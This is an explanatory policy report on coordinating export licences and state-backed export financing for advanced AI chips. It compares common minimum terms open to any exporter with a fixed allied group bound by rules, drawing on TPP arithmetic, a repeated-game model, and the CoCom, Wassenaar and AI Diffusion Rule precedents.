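# Coordinated Export Controls and Financing Rules for Advanced AI Training Compute

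## How AI chips are licensed and how their export is financed

Companies train advanced AI models on specialised processors called AI chips, usually thousands of them wired together in a data centre. A handful of firms design and make these chips. The governments of the countries where those firms work can use export licences and export finance to influence who gets them. An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item abroad. In export finance, a state bank or insurer lends to the foreign buyer or takes on the risk that the buyer will not pay. The United States applies both to AI chips, through separate agencies, and its licensing rules reach further than those of any of its allies.

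### The chips and who makes them

The most important processors for training are data-centre accelerators, which are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The H100 combines one logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic, with five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough that the die doesn't sit idle. The H200, released in 2024, is essentially the same chip with more and better memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Both chips still power some of the largest American AI data centres, the report says, although Nvidia has since released a more powerful generation called Blackwell.

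Each stage of production has very few suppliers. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the best-known accelerators. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the logic dies for both. High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print circuit patterns on cutting-edge dies. A newcomer at any of these stages would need a great deal of money and years of practice, and would still have to buy from the specialists at the other stages.

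No single government therefore controls the whole chip supply chain. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies chip design as the American strength and lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as countries that control other chokepoints. It also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that a typical chip's inputs may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its final customer.

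Chipmaking capacity is scarce as well as concentrated. IFP notes that Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and Blackwell chips use much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity. When supply is tight, building accelerators for one country leaves fewer for others.

### How the rules measure a chip

American regulators distinguish these accelerators from ordinary processors by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, counts as two operations.

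The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Starting from 16-bit operations gives the same result. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, calculates the H100's 16-bit rate from its hardware. The chip has 528 tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. Each performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. That makes about 989.4 trillion operations a second, and multiplying 989.4 by the bit length, 16, gives about 15,830. Halving the bit length doubles the number of operations the H100 can do, and multiplying by bit length cancels this out. Otherwise, a chip's score would depend on which kind of arithmetic the seller chose to quote.

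Nvidia's advertised rates can mislead because some assume "structured sparsity", in which two of every four values are zero and the chip skips them. Lockwood explains that this doubles the effective rate without the chip doing any more arithmetic. TPP uses the dense rate, which excludes this doubling. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* uses the dense rate to calculate a TPP of 15,832 for the H200.

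The H100 and H200 thus have identical scores, although the H200's extra memory makes it better at running trained models. IFP puts both at almost ten times the thresholds for American controls. Newer chips score far higher. National Law Review (2026) lists about 36,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 54,000 for its B300.

TPP is the most important test of a chip but not the only one. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes three criteria in use since October 2023: TPP, performance density (roughly, TPP divided by die area), and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The first version of the controls, in 2022, had also tested how fast chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia designed chips for China to stay under that limit, and American officials later judged that these chips gave "nearly comparable" capability for training.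 The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of them, the H800, according to CSIS. The 2023 criteria closed that gap, but they also cover some gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips.

### What a licence covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Department of Commerce, issues the licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its stated concern is military, and it argues in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

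If an American manufacturer sells 100 servers, each holding eight H100s, to a Malaysian data-centre company and ships them from Texas, the shipment is an export. If the Malaysian company later sends the servers to Thailand, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If it gives them to another company in Malaysia, or changes their use there, that is an in-country transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines all three, and any of them can require a licence. The servers remain under American jurisdiction after they have left the country and belong to a foreign company.

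The foreign direct product rule extends American export regulations to some goods that never enter the United States, such as servers assembled in Taiwan and shipped straight to Malaysia. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is itself such a product. Major components include any equipment essential to production, even testing equipment. Since modern chip factories depend on American tools, a die fabricated in Taiwan falls within the rule.

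For advanced computing chips, the rule also has a destination test, which covers items bound for "any location worldwide". A separate provision covers foreign-made goods that contain controlled American parts, generally when those parts make up more than 25 per cent of the goods' value, or more than 10 per cent for a few heavily restricted destinations.

Falling under the regulations does not by itself mean that a shipment needs a licence. That depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. CSIS sorts the main requirements by what triggers them:

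- A list-based control applies to a type of item. The Bureau of Industry and Security added certain high-bandwidth memory to its list in December 2024, for example.
- An end-user control applies to a named buyer, usually through the Entity List, a register of companies and institutions whose activities the US government considers contrary to its interests.
- An end-use control applies because of what the item will do or whom it will serve.
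- A services control restricts what American companies and citizens may do to help a foreign project, even when the project involves no American goods.

The Malaysian sale needs a licence because of the item and the destination. Malaysia has been on the list of countries for which these chips require a licence since November 2026, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The exporter has to state the order's total TPP in its application, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. For 800 chips, that is 800 × 15,832, or about 12.7 million. About 352 B200s would have the same total.

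Officials review licence applications under a policy set by the rules, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case judgement. The October 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that needed a licence. The location of a parent company's headquarters also mattered, so a company in Singapore with a parent headquartered in China faced the same presumption of denial as one in China.

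### How a state helps the buyer pay

The same Malaysian sale shows how export finance works. Suppose the servers cost $30 million, and the buyer can put down $5 million and must borrow the other $25 million over five years. (The price and the interest rates here are invented.) A commercial bank, unsure that a young data-centre company will survive, asks for 9 per cent a year. If the buyer repays $5 million of principal each year, it will pay $6.75 million in interest in total.

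An export credit agency (a state bank or insurer that supports its own country's exports) can improve on this in several ways. One is a direct loan, in which the agency lends the $25 million itself. At 6 per cent, the buyer pays $4.5 million in interest and saves $2.25 million.

Under a guarantee, the commercial bank still makes the loan, but the agency promises to repay the bank if the buyer does not. This moves most of the bank's risk to the government, so the bank can charge closer to 6 per cent. The agency charges a fee for the guarantee. If that fee is $750,000 and the buyer pays it, the saving falls to $1.5 million. The government lends nothing at the outset and loses money only if the buyer defaults.

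Insurance protects a seller or bank that gives credit. The manufacturer lets the Malaysian company pay in instalments and buys a policy from the agency, which compensates the manufacturer if the company stops paying. Without the policy, the manufacturer might refuse to offer instalments.

Loan terms other than the interest rate also matter. Spreading repayment over ten years would halve the principal due each year, to $2.5 million, which could help a company still looking for customers more than a lower rate would. An agency that wants its own exporter to win the sale can also accept a smaller down payment or charge a smaller fee.

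The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) is the country's export credit agency. It offers insurance and guarantees for medium-term transactions, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. It has recently relaxed its American content requirements for AI exports whose technology the Commerce Department designates.

### Two gates for one sale

The sale of the servers to Malaysia therefore goes through two reviews. First, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks who will use the chips and whether that use threatens American security. If it refuses a licence, the sale ends, because shipping without one would be illegal whether the servers came from Texas or Taiwan. Second, EXIM asks whether it has a reasonable assurance of repayment. If it refuses financing, the sale is still legal, and the buyer can pay cash, borrow at 9 per cent, or go to a competing supplier whose government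 offers better credit.

A government can attach conditions to a chip sale, such as security standards for the data centre or limits on who may rent its capacity, through either an export licence or a loan. Licence conditions bind every buyer that needs a licence, while loan conditions don't reach buyers that decline the loan, as a rich buyer may. But a lender can make a compliant purchase cheaper than the alternatives, whereas a licensing office can only withhold permission or grant it on terms.

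### The American rules since 2022

The licensing gate has moved often, and not always in the same direction.

- On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced its controls on advanced chips for China and on items for Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave China's military modernisation as a reason.
- In October 2023 the bureau replaced the chip criteria and extended the controls to more countries, and to companies abroad with headquarters in China. Most of these changes took effect on 17 November.
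- In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing system for the whole world.
- In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule.
- On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China, including the H200.
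- On 19 November 2026 a rule on remote access, the renting of chips in someone else's data centre, came into force.

The last of these also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes keeping that reach as a major development.

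Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The technology is the same, because the order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, points to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Agencies need not alter earlier regulations, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, so both sets of names are in use. EXIM now calls its programme the ExportSI Initiative, while the programme's contact mailbox is still called ExportAI. Accounts from before the order, such as HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*, call the government's wider export effort the American AI Exports Program.

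### The question

However far American jurisdiction extends, other governments also affect the market for AI chips. After the 2022 controls, an American official told Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". According to CSIS, no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, though most can control some chips and equipment under their own laws. Other governments have export credit agencies too, and can offer a buyer the loan that EXIM refused. The question is whether exporting and lending governments can govern both licensing and financing through common minimum terms and informal coordination, without a treaty or a fixed list of members. Each government would apply the minimum terms and could set stricter ones.

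Supporters of common minimum terms would let any exporter adopt them, and would attach the obligations to each transaction rather than to membership in a group. Advocates of a fixed group want binding rules among a closed set of allies, so that each member knows what the others have promised. Defenders of national discretion would let each government decide case by case and bargain over chips in bilateral deals. Critics of exclusive controls oppose shutting out any country, and expect excluded buyers to turn to Chinese chips.

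## The case for common minimum terms open to any exporter

Common minimum terms would set one floor for export licences and another for state-backed credit. No one appears to have proposed the whole design. Its parts come from existing instruments and from proposals that cover only one half.

The nearest official statement is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It calls for "plurilateral controls", meaning controls agreed among a group of willing countries, to avoid relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies. It asks allies not to "backfill", or supply what the United States has refused to sell, and those that do would face the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs. It also directs EXIM and other American finance agencies to help with AI export deals that meet US-approved security requirements. The plan therefore addresses both licensing and lending, but the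 controls it proposes are American ones, and the exports are for countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". It also mentions inducing allies to cooperate, though it gives no examples of incentives, as Export Compliance Daily noted in *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement*.

Other proposals are narrower or more exclusive. Rogowsky (2026), in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*, recommends a "Tech Control Alliance" with common control lists and shared licence data, starting with the G7 and expanding from there. This would provide much of the licensing half. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would restrict access to chips for countries that do not join. On financing, the heads of the G7 export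 credit agencies discussed cooperation on AI when they met in April 2026 but did not mention licences, according to their communiqué, *Heads of G7 Export Credit Agencies* (2026).

### The licensing floor

A size threshold would spare officials from reviewing small purchases, such as a single server for a university. Reuters saw a draft American rule in March 2026 with requirements that rose with the size of the installation, as The Indian Express reported in *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. Installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could be exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter monitored them and the buyer ran software that kept the chips from joining a larger cluster. Buyers wanting up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give Washington assurances. Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits from American officials.

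A common floor could borrow these steps but would work better if it measured them in TPP. A thousand H100s have about 15.8 million TPP and a thousand B300s have 54 million, so a limit on the number of chips would loosen with each new generation. Officials would also have to add up each buyer's orders, because otherwise a buyer could split one large purchase into many small ones. The AI Diffusion Rule had cumulative caps of this kind for each company and country, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes.

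For sales above the threshold, the exporter would have to find out who owns the buyer and who will use the chips. An American rule of January 2025, addressed largely to chip factories and packaging companies, introduced a "Know Your Customer" form and new reporting duties. It was still in force in August 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The common minimum terms would apply similar checks to data-centre operators and their main tenants.

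The buyer would then commit in writing not to resell the chips, move them or rent them to prohibited users without permission. The clause on renting matters because a data-centre company may never use its own chips. The November 2026 rule puts more scrutiny on sales to such companies, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

The American Data Center Validated End-User programme already offers a model for site security. It approves operators in advance, under what CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* calls "rigorous compliance measures", and suppliers can then ship to them without a separate licence each time. Exporting governments could agree to accept one another's approvals, so that a data centre with three suppliers would not face three sets of inspections. After delivery, the operator would report at fixed intervals how many chips it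 holds, where they are and who rents them. Electronic location checks might help verify those reports.

Under the last licensing term, a government that refuses a sale would tell the other exporting governments who the buyer and its parent company are, the site, the total TPP and the reason for the refusal. Older export control groups already exchange such notices. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, has a no-undercut rule, under which a member that wants to approve an essentially identical sale first consults the member that refused it. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, members may approve a sale that another member has refused, but for more sensitive goods they have to tell the other members that they have done so.

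Common minimum terms for chip exports would need a no-undercut rule close to the Australia Group's, but a refusal should trigger it only if the refusing government's notice identifies a minimum term that the buyer failed to meet. A government might also refuse a sale to gain leverage in a tariff dispute, or because its own rules are stricter than the common ones. If every such refusal bound all other exporters, the strictest government would in effect set the terms for everyone.

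### The financing floor

The most important financing term would bar state agencies from lending, guaranteeing or insuring until the exporter held a licence that met the licensing floor. Otherwise an agency could commit hundreds of millions of dollars before the licensing decision, which would give its government a financial reason to approve the licence.

The remaining terms limit competition on credit. They set a maximum tenor (repayment period), a minimum fee for the risk the agency takes, and a minimum down payment. They also require an agency to notify the others before it commits. Each of these terms has a counterpart in the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2025), a "Gentlemen's Agreement" among eleven participants that covers state-backed export credit repaid over two years or more.

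The Arrangement also offers a model for admitting newcomers. It has annexes for particular sectors, and those for aircraft and ships have different participants from the main agreement. An annex for AI chips could likewise include an exporter that has never joined the main agreement.

### Attaching duties to the sale

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer's treatment depended heavily on which of three tiers its country was in. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore, all in the second tier, objected to the idea that they had to stay behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). Common minimum terms would have no tiers. A government would take on duties when it licensed or financed a sale above the threshold, and only for that sale, so a country that exported one large cluster in ten years would apply the terms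 once.

The Arrangement already has one duty of this sort. A participant competing for a sale must answer a non-participant's questions about its financial terms as it would answer another participant, provided the non-participant does the same (Council of the EU, 2023).

Without a treaty, governments need some other reason to apply the terms, and an American rule of September 2024 provides one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed new worldwide licence requirements on certain chipmaking equipment, quantum computing items and 3D-printing technology. It also created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which lets exporters skip the licence when the destination country has equivalent controls on the same item. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) explains that multilateral regimes adopt controls unanimously, and that the relevant regime had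 not yet adopted these. The exception let governments that were ready go ahead without waiting for the rest.

Eligibility is set separately for each item. BIS's table *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2 December 2024) lists fourteen foreign countries for quantum computers but only five for 3D-printing equipment. Japan is listed for quantum computers but not for 3D-printing equipment, so a country can qualify for one technology without promising anything about another. South Korea and Taiwan do not appear in the table.

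BIS still offered the exception in August 2026, and its *License exceptions* page describes the exception's scope in the same three fields. The December 2024 table contains no AI chips, so it is a precedent only for the form of the rule, and that form would need two changes to suit chips.

First, IEC makes it easier to ship to a country with equivalent controls, but a common floor mainly needs to reward governments for reviewing their own companies' sales to other countries. Suppose a Taiwanese company assembles servers and sells them to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule requires an American licence for that sale even if Taiwan has examined it thoroughly. If Washington waived its own review whenever Taiwan applied the common terms, the exporter would deal with one licensing office instead of two. That would be a stronger inducement than IEC, because exporters would have got licences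 for many of the countries IEC benefits anyway. BIS reviews applications for a listed group of partner countries with a presumption of approval.

The second change concerns who judges equivalence. BIS alone decides which countries enter its table. Common minimum terms open to any exporter would need published criteria, so that a government could tell in advance whether it qualified.

### Why a government might keep to the terms

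A simple game shows when two exporting governments would keep to common minimum terms if nobody enforced them. In each period, each government either keeps to the terms or undercuts them, and the payoffs here are invented for illustration. If both keep to the terms, each gets 3. If only one undercuts, it takes the other's sales and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both undercut, each gets 1, because they share the same buyers on worse terms.

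If the game is played only once, undercutting pays whatever the other government does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Repetition can change this. Suppose each government starts by keeping to the terms, and undercuts for good once it discovers that the other has cheated. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period, and let k be the number of periods before discovery. Permanent restraint is then worth 3/(1 − δ). A government that cheats gets 5 in each of the first k periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

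δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

δ has to be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one period, and at least 0.84 (the fourth root of 0.5) if it takes four. With quarterly periods, a government that would be discovered after four quarters will hold back only if it values next year's payoff at half of this year's or more. If discovery takes one quarter, valuing it at about 6 per cent is enough.

The discount factor reflects both a government's patience and the chance that the arrangement will survive into the next period. An election or a new chip design could end the arrangement. A government with a pure discount factor of 0.95 and an 85 per cent chance of continuation has a combined δ of about 0.81. It would keep to the terms if discovery took three periods, but not if it took four.

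When exporters notify rivals after a sale, they reduce the gain from undercutting by shortening k, the delay before rivals respond. Notice before the buyer commits can remove that gain altogether, because rivals learn of the offer while the buyer is still choosing.

Matching gives exporters the right to offer the same terms as a competitor that has gone below the floor, which reduces the payoff from cheating. If rivals can match quickly enough to cut that payoff from 5 to 3.5, the threshold falls from 0.5 to (3.5 − 3)/(3.5 − 1) = 0.2. If cheating is discovered after four periods, the required δ falls from about 0.84 to about 0.67.

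Matching is suitable only for credit, though. Matching another agency's smaller down payment costs some public money, but if one government skips its customer checks and others do the same, chips go to the buyers the checks are meant to stop. A breach of the licensing floor therefore needs a different response, such as the loss of the American waiver.

The two governments in the model are equals, whereas real exporters differ greatly in size. A small supplier that wins few sales under common terms might value restraint at 2, which raises its threshold to 0.75 if discovery takes one period and 0.93 if it takes four. Governments in the model also care only about sales. A real government that thinks a buyer is dangerous will refuse it whatever others do, which helps the floor, but the same concern weakens the punishment, since Washington is unlikely to answer an ally's careless sale by selling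 to a Chinese military laboratory itself. The model also omits suppliers outside the arrangement. If one of them fills refused orders, restraint is worth less to everyone inside.

### A 50-megawatt data centre

Suppose a Malaysian company plans a data centre with 50 megawatts of power for computing. Assume, in round figures, that each B200, with its share of servers, networking and cooling, needs 2 kilowatts and costs $40,000. The site can then hold 25,000 chips, which cost $1 billion and have a total TPP of about 900 million. That is 57 times the TPP of a thousand H100s, so the sale is far above any plausible threshold. At 25,000 chips, the draft American rule would also have called for an assurance from the Malaysian government.

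The exporter's customer check shows that the company has promised 30 per cent of its capacity, or 7,500 chips, to a Singaporean firm whose parent is in China. The licensing office asks the company to drop this tenant or accept limits on what the tenant may run. The company declines, so the office refuses the licence and notifies the other exporters, naming the tenant as the reason.

The company now approaches a supplier in a second country, which offers accelerators with the same total TPP. Officials there find the refusal notice and consult the first government. They can't approve the same plan, but they can approve the sale if the company resolves the reason for the refusal by replacing the tenant with a Malaysian bank, signing the undertakings and passing a security inspection. The first supplier then loses the order, which may make its government hesitate to refuse next time. A rule that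 gave the first supplier a chance to bid on the revised plan would reduce that hesitation.

If the foreign direct product rule covers both suppliers' chips, Washington alone could block the second sale. The notice is most useful when the second supplier's chips fall outside American jurisdiction or Washington has waived its own review.

Once it has a licence, the company looks for a loan. Suppose the financing floor requires 20 per cent down, repayment within five years and a fee of 3 per cent of the loan. The company pays $200 million down and a $24 million fee, borrows $800 million and repays $160 million of principal a year. Another export credit agency hopes to win the order for its own country's server maker and would prefer to offer 10 per cent down, ten years to repay and a 1 per cent fee. The company would then need $109 million at the start instead of $224 million, and would repay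 $90 million of principal a year.

That offer is attractive to the buyer but risky for the lender. After five years the company would still owe $450 million on chips several generations out of date, and the agency could recover little by seizing them. Under the common minimum terms, the second agency would have to announce its offer before committing to it, and the first could match it. If it did, both governments would face more risk and neither exporter would gain an advantage. An agency that expects this has little reason to make the offer.

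### Whether the floor would be too low

The main objection is that terms acceptable to every exporter may be too weak to matter. A government that wants chip sales more than it fears misuse will accept signed forms but resist inspections and binding refusals. The minimum terms might then do harm by giving weak checks the standing of an international norm.

Recent evidence gives this objection some support. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 describes how the United States used bilateral trade agreements to obtain commitments from several countries to align with its export controls. It also acknowledges that partners' controls still differ from American ones, particularly on chipmaking equipment. A financing floor would need tighter limits and earlier disclosure, but the G7 agencies seem to be moving in the opposite direction. Their heads agreed in April 2026 to work together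 on the next revision of the Arrangement, but they spoke of "enhanced financing flexibilities" and questioned the purpose of further transparency.

Common minimum terms don't have to start at the level the most reluctant exporter will accept. Under License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the technical standard and offered easier trade to any country that met it, so no government could lower the standard by holding out. Eight foreign countries qualified for at least one item on 6 September 2024, and fourteen did by 2 December, without any loosening of the standard. But BIS had negotiated with partners beforehand, and some had adopted their controls before the exception existed. The dates show how quickly BIS recognised equivalent controls, and are little evidence of whether the exception persuaded anyone to adopt them.

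The United States could also keep refusing sales that the common terms would allow, and other exporters would at least have to check the customer and report what they sold. Even modest terms would be an improvement where an exporter now has none.

This reply is more convincing for licences than for loans. Washington can offer access to American technology, and waive its own review, for governments that meet a demanding standard. No lender has a comparable reward, so strict minimum financing terms would depend on lending agencies' fear that rivals will match whatever they offer.

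## The case for a fixed group of allies with binding rules

Advocates of a fixed group want a few allied governments to accept legal duties, so that a member that fills an order another member has refused breaks a rule and faces a penalty. Common minimum terms would rely instead on each government's fear of what its rivals might do next, and advocates doubt that this fear is strong enough.

In the game between two exporting governments, undercutting a rival once earns 2 more than restraint. If every breach were detected, a penalty above 2 would make restraint the better choice, even if the two governments never dealt with each other again. If only one breach in four were detected, the penalty would have to exceed 8. A binding rule therefore needs someone to find breaches and someone willing to punish an ally for them.

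Breaches are easier to find in a small group because each member has fewer governments to watch. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that when countries act alone, gaps open between their national rules, and circumvention tends to happen there. It concludes that layered controls need "shared architecture and alliances that bind them".

### The bills before Congress

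The 2026 Just Security article *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes a "CoCom 2.0", named after the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. The new group would consist of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would control chipmaking equipment first and the rest of the semiconductor supply chain later.

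Chipmaking equipment comes first because a country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them, and companies outside the United States sell many of the machines it would need. *STATEMENT*, by the Vandenberg Coalition, a conservative foreign-policy group, objects that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service this equipment in China while American companies cannot.

Two bills would write the idea into law. One, the STRIDE Act (H.R. 6058), would direct the Secretary of State to seek aligned equipment controls, joint enforcement and shared information about end users among the countries that produce semiconductor technology. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act* (2025), also has a procedure for countries that do not cooperate. The Secretary would explain how the country fell short,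 and a review board would have 21 days to decide on a response. The Secretary could recommend applying the foreign direct product rule to that country's products and adding its companies to the Entity List. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to LegiList's *STRIDE Act*. The bill is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach to the annual defence bill.

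The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170), which is among those three, sets deadlines. The committee advanced it on 22 April 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), it would work as follows:

1. Within 90 days, American agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment and the factories in China and other countries of concern that make advanced chips.
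2. Diplomats meanwhile ask the allies that produce such equipment to adopt equivalent controls.
3. After 240 days, which the Commerce Department can extend once by up to 60, the agencies either certify that every ally has done so or give Congress a list of those that have not.
4. The Commerce Department then imposes American controls on equipment exported from the listed countries. These reach any foreign-made item with more than zero American content, far below the ordinary thresholds.
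5. If a listed country later adopts the controls, the department may lift its own. If that country weakens them again, the department has to reimpose its controls.

As first introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gave allies 150 days, with a possible extension of 90. Press accounts in early December gave both 150 days and eight months for the current version. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed agreed to its inclusion. Negotiators had softened one provision, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers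 push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has given technical advice on the bill without endorsing it.

Both bills would impose duties on American officials and require no ally to sign anything, so neither would create the group its supporters describe. The MATCH Act doesn't list members. It defines an "allied supplier country" as any country that makes the key equipment and is not a country of concern, so the Netherlands would qualify without joining and could not withdraw. This closes a loophole in treaties, which countries can decline to sign. But it gives allies no vote on what the controls cover and no remedy if Washington relaxes its own controls.

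### CoCom and the Toshiba case

CoCom began work in 1950 and came to include the United States and sixteen allies. The members kept common lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and each government issued its own licences. Selling the more sensitive goods to the Soviet bloc required an exception. The committee worked by consensus, so any member could block an exception or a change to the lists.

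CoCom had a closed membership but no treaty, and Just Security calls it "voluntary and informal". The penalty came from an American law, the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end military, economic and financial assistance to any country that allowed controlled goods to reach the Soviet bloc. That threat weakened as Western Europe needed less American aid.

The best-known breach became public in 1987. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. American officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine got the sales past the Japanese authorities by describing the machines as a simpler model that CoCom permitted. An insider at a trading company wrote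 to CoCom about the sales in 1985, but Japanese officials investigated and at first found nothing wrong.

CoCom could not impose penalties itself. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine and two of its employees, and lengthened prison terms for illegal exports. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

The common list helped here because it gave Japan and Norway a clear rule to enforce once the facts were known. But closed membership did not prevent the sales, which became a public scandal only about three years after the last one. A company had deceived its country's licensing office, and neither government had set out to undercut an ally. A stricter duty on governments would have done little to stop that deception without better inspection.

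### Consensus with Russia inside

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was set up in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Its founding document rules out controls directed against any particular state. Members usually add items only once a year, and an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions, according to CSIS. Since 2022 Russia has vetoed updates, keeping new controls on emerging technologies off the list.

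Consensus becomes harder as a group grows, even when no member intends to obstruct. If each member independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all six members of the proposed new group would agree 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). A group of 17, the size of CoCom, would agree 42 per cent of the time, and a group of 42 would agree only 12 per cent of the time. These figures are probably too low for real allies, who influence one another. In a group of any size, one member determined to block a proposal can prevent consensus.

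Like-minded members of the Wassenaar Arrangement now use an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". They agree informally on controls that Russia would block, and each adds them to its national law, as several did with the quantum computing controls that License Exception IEC recognises. But no member is legally required to adopt the controls.

The advocates' best evidence that informal agreement is too weak comes from controls on chipmaking equipment. In January 2023 the United States reached what Rogowsky calls a "mutual understanding" with the Netherlands and Japan. The three governments never published its terms. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March, but Japan's controls took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile equipment. CSIS cites customs data showing that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking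 equipment in June and July 2023, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. According to Just Security, the Netherlands did not require licenses for some older lithography machines until September 2024. Chinese manufacturers have since used machines of this kind to print finer patterns than the machines were designed for, by exposing the same layer several times.

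The agreed controls were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens who helped advanced Chinese chip factories. The deal also had no list of prohibited buyers and no controls on supplies for Chinese equipment makers.

A binding agreement could have covered those omissions, but it may not have prevented the stockpiling, which happened because governments announced controls before they applied them. Parliaments would have to debate and ratify a treaty in public, giving buyers even longer to stockpile. The MATCH Act would give Chinese buyers between five and ten months' notice, depending on the version and on whether Washington granted the extension.

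### A fixed list for AI chips

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied a fixed list to AI chips themselves. The first of its three tiers held eighteen close allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, which could import chips largely without licences. Most of the world was in the second tier, and countries under American arms embargoes were in the third.

Each second-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards it. A government that gave Washington assurances about its export controls and technology security could double its quota, and data-centre operators that passed a security review could import more under separate limits. The hypothetical 50-megawatt data centre in Malaysia, at about 900 million TPP, would have exceeded the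 country's basic three-year quota.

The list included ten European Union member states but left out the other seventeen, among them Poland, Portugal and Austria, and the European Commission objected to the unequal treatment. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, arguing that it would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier.

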